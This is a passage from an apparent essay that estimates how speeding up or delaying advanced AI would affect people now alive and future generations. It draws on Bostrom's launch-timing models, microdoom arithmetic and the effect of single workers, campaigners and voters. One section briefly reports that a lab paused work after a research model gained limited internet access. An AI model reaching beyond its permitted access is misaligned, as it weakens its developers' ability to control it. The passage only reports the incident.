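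A reply to the post argued that the real divide is over whether people count distant generations, not whether they are selfish. That is right in this example, because most adults now alive would die during a 70-year wait, so someone who wants the best for all of them faces much the same choice as the 55-year-old. The selfish and person-affecting objectives conflict more over short delays, which most young people would survive and many old people would not.

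### Replies to the case for haste

One commenter on the 2023 post replied that AGI seemed so close that people could improve their own odds of survival more by helping it go well than by speeding it up. Forecasts have moved earlier since then, so speeding it up could now save even less time.

Commenters also suggested cryonics, preserving a dead person's body or brain at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. A sceptic argued that someone who gives cryonics a 10% chance of making them immortal, and AI a 20% chance, should prefer AI. Another commenter answered that the 10% should be compared with how much hurrying AI would raise the 20%. This is the right comparison, because AI may arrive in time without being hurried, and cryonics is a backup if it doesn't. Cryonics also adds no risk for anyone else. But it is a poor option for someone who also wants to save their family.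 One commenter couldn't persuade his 95-year-old grandfather in India to sign up, and had found no facility there that would preserve him.

The same commenter, a doctor, was about 70% confident that medicine could reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year every year, within 20 years without AGI. He based this on replacing organs and on better treatments for cancer and obesity, and admitted that the brain would be harder. If he is right, speeding up AGI helps only people who can't live that long. A supporter of the post called the chance of any such progress without AI negligible. Seventy per cent seems much too high, but any probability well above zero weakens the claim that AGI is a young person's only hope.

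Many people also care about what happens after they die. One commenter didn't want the timing of AGI to depend on their own life expectancy, and thought most decent people would give their lives to save their civilisation. When someone else mentioned firefighters and soldiers, a supporter of speeding up AI answered that people in those jobs accept a small chance of death, and that few would take the job if it were certain to kill them within five years.

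A more philosophical objection was that values drift. Even if the first advanced AI shares human values, its successors may not, so preventing a catastrophe might only delay the loss of the future. The interests of people now alive would then matter relatively much more. But the objection holds only if gradual drift is about as bad as extinction. A critic replied that it is a much smaller loss if our descendants grow richer and come to want different things than if an alien species kills everyone.

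### The effect of one small project

An individual can act on these arguments only if one person's work can change when advanced AI arrives. A post on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, estimated the effect of one small project. An engineer was building a tool to automate part of coding, and doubted that it did significant harm. The post assumed that the tool was an average capabilities project taking 400 hours, or a fifth of a working year, and that such work makes AI arrive sooner and makes it riskier. On these assumptions, the project would shorten the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or 370 hours for every hour of work. Spread over 8 billion people, that is about 0.07 seconds each.

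One commenter objected that the danger comes from advancing the frontier of research, which happens mainly at the leading AI companies. Average capabilities work might even slow progress by distracting people from the frontier. For this tool, the main question was whether researchers at those companies would use it. The author agreed that one might then learn little about this project from an average, and that the engineer might do less harm with a side project than in a job at a leading company.

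Another commenter complained that the calculation left out the benefits. The author first answered that the engineer already knew about them, but then noticed a bigger gap in the calculation. If nobody can make AI's arrival safer or more dangerous, bringing it forward seems good, because the people who survive gain more than the others lose by dying sooner.

Bostrom's figures support this. If the risk that advanced AI kills everyone is the same whenever it arrives, bringing it forward by a year would save up to 62 million people from ordinary deaths, and those who survived its arrival would gain an average of 1,400 years each. If AI did kill everyone, 8 billion people would each die a year sooner. The expected gain in years of life is larger than the expected loss unless the risk is above about 92%. For people now alive, most of the case against haste therefore depends on whether waiting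 would make AI safer.

### One worker among 50,000

A simple model gives an upper limit for an ordinary worker. Suppose that 50,000 people working for five years would produce advanced AI, so the job takes 250,000 person-years. One more person who works for the whole period brings the date forward by

250,000/50,000 − 250,000/50,001 = 0.0001 years, or about 53 minutes.

If AI arrives 53 minutes sooner, a 30-year-old avoids about 0.13 micromorts of ordinary risk before it arrives, and a 75-year-old avoids about 2.8. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 6,200 people who would have died before AI arrived would live to see it.

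But the world also has 53 minutes (0.0001 years) less to prepare. If a year's delay would cut the risk at arrival by one percentage point, losing those 53 minutes raises it by one microdoom, or 8,000 expected deaths. The next table varies the number of workers tenfold in each direction.

| People doing the work | Date brought forward | Ordinary risk avoided, aged 30 | Ordinary risk avoided, aged 75 | Ordinary deaths avoided | Lives lost to added risk |
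|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.8 hours | 1.3 micromorts | 28 micromorts | 62,000 | 80,000 |
| 50,000 | 53 minutes | 0.13 micromorts | 2.8 micromorts | 6,200 | 8,000 |
| 500,000 | 5 minutes | 0.01 micromorts | 0.28 micromorts | 620 | 800 |

The columns for deaths avoided overstate the benefit, because anyone who escapes an ordinary death still has to survive AI's arrival. If the risk at arrival is 25%, only about 4,700 of the 6,200 do. The columns also assume that AI ends ordinary deaths as soon as it arrives. On these assumptions, the extra worker causes more deaths among people now alive than they prevent. The two numbers would be equal if a year's delay cut the risk by about 0.6 of a percentage point. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of workers, which changes the benefit and the harm in the same proportion.

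With the same 25% risk, the 30-year-old lowers their own chance of survival by about 0.9 micromorts, while the 75-year-old raises theirs by about one. Speeding up AI starts to improve a person's own chance of survival when their yearly mortality hazard passes about 1.3%, which Americans reach at roughly 65. A selfish person older than that should welcome faster progress but has almost no reason to work for it, since five years in the job lowers the 75-year-old's risk of death by only about as much as they face in 20 minutes of ordinary living.

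The commenter who recommended safety over speed was probably right for old people as well as young ones. A capable person who enters the safety field soon may avert a few microdooms, and averting each one lowers the risk of death by nearly a micromort for anyone likely to be alive when AI arrives. However, the estimates for safety work depend on a guess about how much the whole field achieves.

In this model, the 400-hour project would bring the date forward by about two minutes. The EA Forum estimate of 17 years of life lost implies a shift of only about a sixth of a second, assuming each death takes away 40 years of life and a year's delay cuts the risk by one percentage point. The two figures are compatible if the 50,000 people work at the frontier and the project is one of a far larger number of projects elsewhere.

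### Why 53 minutes is an upper limit

The model assumes that progress depends only on labour, but researchers also need computing power to train AI systems and run experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double a company's overall pace of progress, because the rest of that progress comes from growth in training compute. She also assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in producing better software, so doubling the rate of software progress takes four times the labour.

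The same assumptions apply to one person. Under them, software accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, and a 1% increase in labour speeds up software by about 0.5%. A 1% increase in labour therefore speeds up overall progress by about 0.25% to 0.33%, which cuts the 53 minutes to between 13 and 18. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers the figure further.

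Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched its recent acceleration by hiring more people, however many it hired. A larger staff is harder to coordinate and, as in safety work, a new hire may contribute less than the average worker or take a job that someone equally good would otherwise have done.

### When AI does part of the research

The model also leaves out AI's own contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which recently moved some forecasts earlier. Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), the measured pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, and METR attributed perhaps 80% of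 the current acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

METR's overall judgement was that the 1.9 figure is uncertain. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. Anthropic staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone.

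Evidence from other companies is mixed. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's October report found no significant overall acceleration of its research. About 88% of code changes still needed human editing. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief said AI was speeding up the company's progress by helping to build new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

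It is also unclear how much more each researcher gets done with AI:

| Basis of the estimate | Output per researcher, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| What OpenAI researchers would give up to keep their coding agents | 1.7 times |
| METR's conversion of an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic | 2.3 to 2.9 times |
| Median guess of 130 Anthropic staff in March 2026 | 4 times |
| Cotra's inference from Anthropic's faster progress | About 10 times |

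The lowest figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher there would have traded 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, the agents raise each person's output by two-thirds. This measure is rough because people may be reluctant to give up their colleagues.

For the second figure, METR (2026) assumed in July that researchers had spent half their time coding. Under its simplest formula, eight times as much code then yields 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much research. The Decoder reported the staff's guess of four and noted that Anthropic itself thought the true number was a bit lower. Part of the gap between these figures and Cotra's is due to newer models, but she also called her own estimate very uncertain.

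As in safety research, a newcomer's effect depends on whether AI multiplies people's work or replaces it. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress by making everyone more productive, so the 50,000 people finish in 2.5 years instead of five. The newcomer is still one worker in 50,000 but has only half as much time to shorten, so the upper limit on their effect falls from 53 minutes to 26. Now suppose AI agents work independently and do nine-tenths of the labour. The newcomer then counts as one worker in 500,000, and the limit is under three minutes.

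The evidence is closer to the first case, at least for now. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes people as choosing research priorities and judging which results to pursue.

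The value of a human worker varies by task, though. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. A person who only monitors training runs now adds little. Computing power could also limit what extra labour achieves. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's acceleration rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

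If someone's work saves an hour today, every later step towards advanced AI happens an hour earlier, including the last. Using each model to help build the next doesn't multiply that hour, however fast progress becomes, and part of it is lost if later steps have to wait for new data centres. The same discovery saves more time when progress is slow than when it is fast, because the field would have taken longer to reach it without that person's help. A capabilities researcher who starts in two years will therefore probably bring forward the arrival of advanced AI by less than an equally good one working now.

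### People who move the date much more

People's contributions vary widely around the average. If 1% of the 50,000 workers do half of the useful work, each of them brings the date forward by about 44 hours, and each of the others by about 27 minutes. METR's access to Anthropic included data attributing progress to individual staff, so companies have some idea of how uneven contributions are, but the public doesn't.

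The most influential people are those who discover an important method or start a leading company. Their effect depends on how long everyone else would have taken to do the same. If rivals would have found the method a month later, its discoverer brings advanced AI forward by at most a month, however important the method is.

AI agents are not yet good substitutes for such people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as useful as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models hadn't seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement in performance, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The study tested only one technique, so it shows little about how agents would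 do at other kinds of discovery.

A founder's effect is harder to judge. Many of a new company's staff would otherwise have worked for its rivals, so the founder is responsible only for the additional people and money that the company attracts. But a new competitor may also push the others to take less care, which would raise the risk when advanced AI arrives even if the arrival date didn't change. The worked example leaves out this effect.

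Suppose that someone brings advanced AI forward by a year, with the same 25% risk at arrival and the same one-point reduction for each year of delay. If they are 75, their own chance of survival rises by about 1.1 percentage points, which is close to the hoped-for gain from living healthily in the 2023 list of six actions. If they are 30, it falls by about 0.9 points, so on these assumptions even a young researcher who could speed up AI this much has no selfish reason to do so. Among everyone now alive, the change would kill 80 million people in expectation and save about 47 million.

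Hardly anyone should expect to have this much influence. A chance of bringing the date forward by a month matters more than the 53-minute limit for ordinary work only if that chance is above about one in 800. Some senior researchers and founders may well have a higher chance than this, and for them the average worker's figure is a poor guide to how much harm or good they could do.

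## Slowing down advanced AI

Delaying advanced AI has the opposite trade-off from speeding it up, because the risk has time to fall but more people die before AI arrives. If the risk at arrival is 25% and falls by one percentage point a year, a year's delay saves 80 million people now alive in expectation but loses about 47 million lives. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls and how many people die in the meantime.

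### When waiting pays

Suppose that advanced AI could arrive now, with risk r, or in a year, with a risk that is lower by d. A person lives past an immediate arrival with probability 1 − r. If AI comes a year later, they first have to live through the year. With a mortality hazard of m, their chance is

(1 − m) × (1 − r + d).

This beats 1 − r when d is larger than m(1 − r)/(1 − m). Since m is small for most people, the rule is close to

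d > m × (1 − r).

Delaying advanced AI raises a person's chance of being alive after it arrives as long as the yearly fall in AI risk is greater than their yearly chance of dying from other causes times their chance of surviving AI's arrival. When AI risk is high, a smaller yearly fall is enough, because someone who dies during the delay might have died when AI arrived anyway.

The next table gives the smallest yearly fall in risk, in percentage points, that makes waiting worthwhile. The last column uses the world's current death rate of about 0.78% a year.

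| Risk at arrival | Aged 30 | Aged 75 | Everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

If the risk starts at 25% and falls by one percentage point a year, the 75-year-old shouldn't wait. The 30-year-old should wait the full 25 years until the risk is gone, because even at 55 their annual risk of dying will be below 1%.

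For everyone now alive, the rule converts days of delay into microdooms. About 170,000 people die each day, and a microdoom is equivalent to 8,000 lives, so a day of delay loses as many lives as 21 microdooms. A year of delay is equivalent to nearly 0.8 of a percentage point of risk. If the risk at arrival is 25%, the figure falls to about 16 microdooms a day.

Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, has a rule of the same form for humanity as a whole. In place of one person's mortality hazard, it uses the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. If the risk from AI falls by a constant proportion each year, waiting stops paying when the risk reaches

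r = m/(m + k),

where k is the rate of decline (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). With a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. With the mortality hazards used above, the stopping point is 7% for everyone now alive and 21% for the 75-year-old. For the 30-year-old it is about 1% at today's hazard, but somewhat higher in practice, because their hazard would rise during the wait.

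### Bostrom's model

The most detailed work on the timing of AI for people now alive is Bostrom's. He compares advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and begins with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. The launch is worth it for any x below 97%. If AI didn't stop ageing and gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

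The 97% applies only if waiting is impossible or useless. When safety research can lower the risk, he asks which launch date gives the most expected years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁

Here t is the number of years until launch, p₀ is the risk today, and k is the rate at which that risk declines. The annual mortality hazard is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before launch. The second is the chance of living until launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years of life expected afterward.

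The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This is nearly the same as Binder's formula. The small difference, m₁, appears because a year spent waiting is also a year of life.

The starting risk determines how long people should wait, but not the risk they should finally accept. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches 19%, whether it started at 50% or 95%. If it falls by 50% a year, they should hold out for 3.4%. These are some of his results:

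| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

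(His published table has 14 years where this one has 31, which is what his formula gives.) The longest waits come with high risks and fairly slow progress, because the work is soon done if progress is very fast, and people gain little by waiting if there is almost no progress.

Some readers objected that 1,400 years is arbitrary, and one thought that assuming a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. But if people can wait while the risk falls by 10% a year, assuming a million years raises the acceptable risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because once the possible gain is very large, the main question is how to maximise the chance of getting it.

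### Impatience and very long lives

Discounting future years weakens this case for haste, as it did the selfish one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never drops from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom also considers that life after AI might be twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier launch. In another version, he assumes that people value extra years less when they already expect many. He uses the formula

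u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

with γ set at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. Doubling someone's remaining years then makes their life 1.67 times as valuable.

The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, with risk falling by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% annual discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
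| The same, and life after AI is twice as good | Now | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The changes are modest, partly because γ is small. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately to double their remaining years (after discounting). Many people would refuse that gamble, and for them the best delay is longer than the table shows.

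### A death rate three times too high

The model uses a constant mortality hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but the wrong pattern of deaths. Only about 0.78% of the world's population dies each year, and most people are young enough to face a small risk now and a much larger one decades later.

In the model, a one-year delay therefore costs nearly 200 million lives, when the real number of deaths is about 62 million. Replacing 2.5% with 0.78% has a large effect on the shorter delays:

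| Starting risk and yearly fall | Bostrom's hazard | Current world death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 11 years |
| 5%, falling by 50% a year | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20%, falling by 50% a year | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The 11-year figure is a little too high, because people now alive would age during the wait and their death rate would rise. Nine years is probably closer. For delays of many decades, the model overestimates survival. It has about 14% of people still alive after 80 years, which is too many for a population whose average age is already over 30.

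The general impression that short delays are harmful comes largely from a death rate that is three times too high. Correcting the rate doesn't change every result, though. If the risk is 5% and falls by only 10% a year, launching immediately still gives people now alive the most years of life.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The date when AGI becomes possible and the date when someone deploys it can be different. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once it exists, they can study the real thing and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, and assumes the following rates:

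- For the first 3.6 months, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
- For the next year, it falls by 25%.
- For the five years after that, it falls by 5% a year in some scenarios and 10% in others.
- From then on, it falls by 2% a year.

The first two periods together cut the risk by nearly half in 1.3 years. The best pause often ends just as one of these periods does, because waiting becomes less productive. These are the best pauses if the risk falls by 5% a year both before AGI is possible and in the third period:

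| When AGI becomes possible | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1 month | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, hurrying would often be best in the model. With AGI five years away and a risk of 20% or 50% today, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He describes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

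The argument for pausing after AGI is stronger than the argument for hurrying to reach it. With a 50% risk today, a 1.3-year pause leaves a 26% risk at launch, and an extra year of research before AGI would lower that by another 1.3 percentage points. Waiting that year also reduces the chance of survival by 1.9 points under his mortality hazard, but by only about 0.6 under the real death rate, which makes waiting the better choice if only survival counts. With a 20% risk today, the extra year adds about 0.5 points and takes away 0.7, so the effects nearly cancel. His assumptions that life after AI is better and that people are impatient still favour haste. The rates of safety progress are guesses, and a burst of progress after AGI would happen only if developers stopped to do the research.

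A pause with a fixed length also ignores what researchers learn during it. In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and test it each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%. The best plan is to launch early if it passes and keep working if it fails. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Even these weak tests improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios. They wouldn't help if a company intended to launch regardless of the results.

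Waiting much longer would also make sense if medicine sharply reduced ordinary death rates before launch. One critic complained that the paper treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would justify later dates, but noted that progress on ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

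### Giving more weight to some people

An average over everyone counts a year of life the same whoever gets it. Many ethical views give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours earlier AI, because the badly off include the old, the sick and the poor, who have the most reason to want it soon.

The opposite follows from the view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The young would then have the strongest claim, because AI could kill them before they reach that age, and the best date would be much later. He rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less worth extending mainly because of illness and loneliness, which advanced AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old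 people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how much weight those lives should get against younger ones.

Concern for family could also affect how much delay or risk people accept. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept more risk for hers. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

Most critics attacked the paper's starting point. One commenter compared its person-affecting perspective to that of someone who will kill anyone to save themselves. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the perspective as a complete view, but thinks it could be part of one. He added that governments mostly neglect people in the distant future and even foreigners alive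 today. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and cited nuclear waste rules made with future centuries in mind.

Even a small concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. People would then live an average of 774 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait another 13 years and cut the risk to 16%.

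Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, raised the question of consent, which the paper doesn't mention. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a small chance of extinction. This objection holds even if the paper's numbers are right. A patient can refuse an operation that would raise their life expectancy, but a company that launches a dangerous AI makes that choice for everyone. Haggstrom also worries that policymakers will take the calculations as advice, although the paper states that they don't support any particular policy.

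Another critic noticed that the go/no-go model gives the same value to two different gambles. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the other, 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The critic found the second horrible, and thought the first was even worse because nobody would be left to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether a risk is acceptable, and that killing people on purpose may be different from letting technology advance. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it also means that the 97% figure is of little use in deciding what anyone should do.

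The same critic suspected that following the model could postpone the launch forever, because if the best wait is three years today, it might still be three years next year. That doesn't happen as long as safety research makes progress, because next year the risk will be lower and the remaining wait will be two years. It could happen for other reasons, for example if the people in charge are always young and healthy and so always prefer to wait.

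Several commenters pointed out that AI could produce outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. The models don't include these outcomes. If safety research also makes them less likely, including them would make waiting more attractive.

### Counting future generations

On the impersonal objective, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese guesses that AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this risk by about one percentage point. He compares this with the risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, which grows by only about 0.003 points a year. On these figures, a delay would reduce risk about 300 times as fast as the other dangers increased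 it.

New technologies are a larger concern. Using Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8% this century, or an average of 0.08 percentage points a year. A delay that lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point would still be well worth it. A delay lasting centuries wouldn't be, because safety research would have diminishing returns while the other dangers continued.

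An older model on the GiveWell blog used more pessimistic figures. The median participant at a conference had estimated a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points were spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, each year without advanced AI would add about 0.16 points of risk. Even that is far below the 0.58 points that make a year's delay break even for people now alive. Someone who counts future generations should therefore accept a delay that reduces risk by much less than someone who counts only people now alive would require.

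A post on the EA Forum questions whether this standard case for delay is utilitarian. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but an AI that killed everyone might build its own. If AIs can be happy or suffer, an impartial utilitarian should count them too. The author concludes that the standard case depends on an unstated preference for the human species. They accept that one could argue on utilitarian grounds that AIs would lack consciousness or have worse goals, but say that people rarely do.

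One commenter replied that nobody had shown an AI civilisation to be as valuable as a human one. The author answered that nobody had shown it to be less valuable either. Another commenter argued that AIs probably wouldn't care about the things people value. The author considered this a human-centred standard for judging AIs.

The post is right that the standard case needs an assumption about what would replace humanity, but a weak one is enough. Suppose that a future run by AI would be worth a fraction f of a human one, while other catastrophes would leave nothing. If the risk from AI is 25% and falls by one point with each year of delay, while other dangers add 0.08 points a year, delay is still worthwhile unless f is above about 92%. Someone who thinks AI successors would be half as valuable as our descendants should therefore still want to wait. But someone who has no idea, and thinks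 a better future is as likely as a worse one, might put f at 1 on average and reject the argument.

The author also claims that people now alive should favour speeding up advanced AI if the risk of extinction is below about 15%, and delaying it if the risk is above about 50%. These thresholds don't account for how quickly the risk would fall during a delay. At a risk of 15%, waiting still saves lives if each year of delay lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

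### How a pause can backfire

All these models treat the date as something people can choose, but someone has to bring about the delay, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that could go wrong. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse a later one that would have done more good. Badly designed rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move research into secret military projects, and the means of enforcing a worldwide ban could help a government become totalitarian. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

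One commenter dismissed most of the list as straw men and thought that a pause in 2026 would hardly be too early. Several of the problems do depend on the kind of pause:

- **A leading company uses up its lead.** It needs no new law, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. This avoids most of the dangers, but leads are now only a few months long.
- **One government imposes a moratorium.** It can last longer, but work may move abroad or into the military.
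- **Many governments agree on a ban.** If they can verify it, nobody gains by cheating. It is also the hardest to arrange and the most likely to become permanent.

A national ban may delay advanced AI by much less time than the ban lasts. If a foreign rival is a year behind and continues at the same speed, even a ten-year ban delays advanced AI by only one year. The ban would also change which country develops it first, which could raise or lower the risk.

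### What one campaigner can achieve

An individual's effect on when advanced AI arrives is roughly the length of the delay, times the chance that the campaign causes it, times the individual's share of the credit. Recent politics gives some idea of the first two. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it hasn't become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

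The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) says this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Strong legislation could mean testing requirements that cause almost no delay, so a long pause is much less likely than a new law.

The next table shows three illustrative cases for someone who campaigns full-time for two years. It uses a 25% risk that falls by one percentage point for each year of delay. The last column subtracts the ordinary deaths that the delay causes.

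| Delay if the campaign succeeds | Chance that it causes the delay | One person's share | Expected delay | Microdooms averted | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 2.6 minutes | 0.05 | 170 |
| 2 years | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 53 minutes | 1 | 3,300 |
| 5 years | 10% | 1 in 500 | 8.8 hours | 10 | 33,000 |

In the middle case, the campaigner offsets one average capabilities worker, who brings advanced AI forward by at most 53 minutes over five years. A safety researcher who averts one microdoom saves up to 8,000 people now alive, more than the campaigner does, because nobody has to wait longer for AI. If each year of delay lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, the campaigner would still avert half a microdoom, but about 700 more people would die on balance.

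As in safety research, one more ordinary campaigner probably adds less than the average campaigner, so dividing the credit equally overstates that person's effect. A skilled organiser or a politician's trusted adviser could easily add more.

The table also leaves out any harm from failed campaigns. In the middle case, the whole campaign averts 1,000 microdooms in expectation. If each failed campaign raised the risk by just 0.05 percentage points, for instance by discrediting people who warn about AI, that would cancel nearly half the benefit. Since campaigns for a pause will usually fail, campaigners need to consider the effects of failure.

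If each of the 1,000 campaigners costs a donor $150,000 a year, the two-year campaign costs $300 million. That is $300,000 per microdoom averted, about twice the unadjusted $160,000 for safety research. After subtracting ordinary deaths, saving the same number of lives costs about $720,000. These figures are as rough as the ones for research, and Karnofsky's adjustment would raise them too.

### One vote

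Voting takes much less effort, but a single vote rarely decides anything. Suppose that 300,000 people vote in a race for the House of Representatives, and that the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere within ten percentage points either way. The chance that one vote decides the race is about 1 in 60,000. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that this one seat decides whether a law delays advanced AI by two years. The expected delay is then

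2 years × 1/60,000 × 1/1,000 = about one second.

Assuming the same risk as before, that second saves, on balance, about one person now alive, roughly the same as a $5,000 donation to global health. The estimate is much too high for a safe seat. It also assumes that the voter knows which candidate would support a useful delay, and many candidates in 2026 campaigned on electricity bills and jobs instead of existential risk.

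One vote is more likely to decide a local ballot. US voters rejected data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in November, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). If 5,000 people vote and the margin could be anywhere within 20 points either way, one vote has about a 1-in-2,000 chance of deciding the result. If losing the site delayed advanced AI by an hour, one vote would add nearly two seconds of delay on average. But the developer may build in the next county instead, which would reduce the delay to almost nothing.

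### A few days at the right time

Companies sometimes pause AI work without being legally required to. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. If OpenAI accounts for a quarter of the world's AI progress and did nothing useful during the 11-day pause, that pause delayed advanced AI by less than three days. If each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, the pause averted about 75 microdooms and led to as many deaths as 44 microdooms would. The real delay was probably shorter, because researchers could prepare their next experiments during the pause.

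The same pause could avert far more risk if it came later. If the risk is 25% when AGI becomes possible and then falls at Bostrom's initial rate of 70% a year, waiting one day averts about 820 microdooms, compared with 27 if the risk falls by one percentage point a year. Ordinary deaths during that day would still offset only about 16 microdooms. Someone with a 1-in-100 chance of persuading the leading developer to wait one more day would avert about eight microdooms, provided that no rival launched first and that safety researchers used the day well. Few people will be in that position, but a company's senior staff, its board and the officials who regulate it might be.

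## Staying alive until advanced AI arrives

People who can't influence when advanced AI arrives, or how dangerous it is, can still try to stay alive until it does. This raises s(t) in the three-factor formula. Some writers argue that staying alive matters much more than people assume, because someone who dies early could now lose centuries of life instead of decades.

### What a micromort costs

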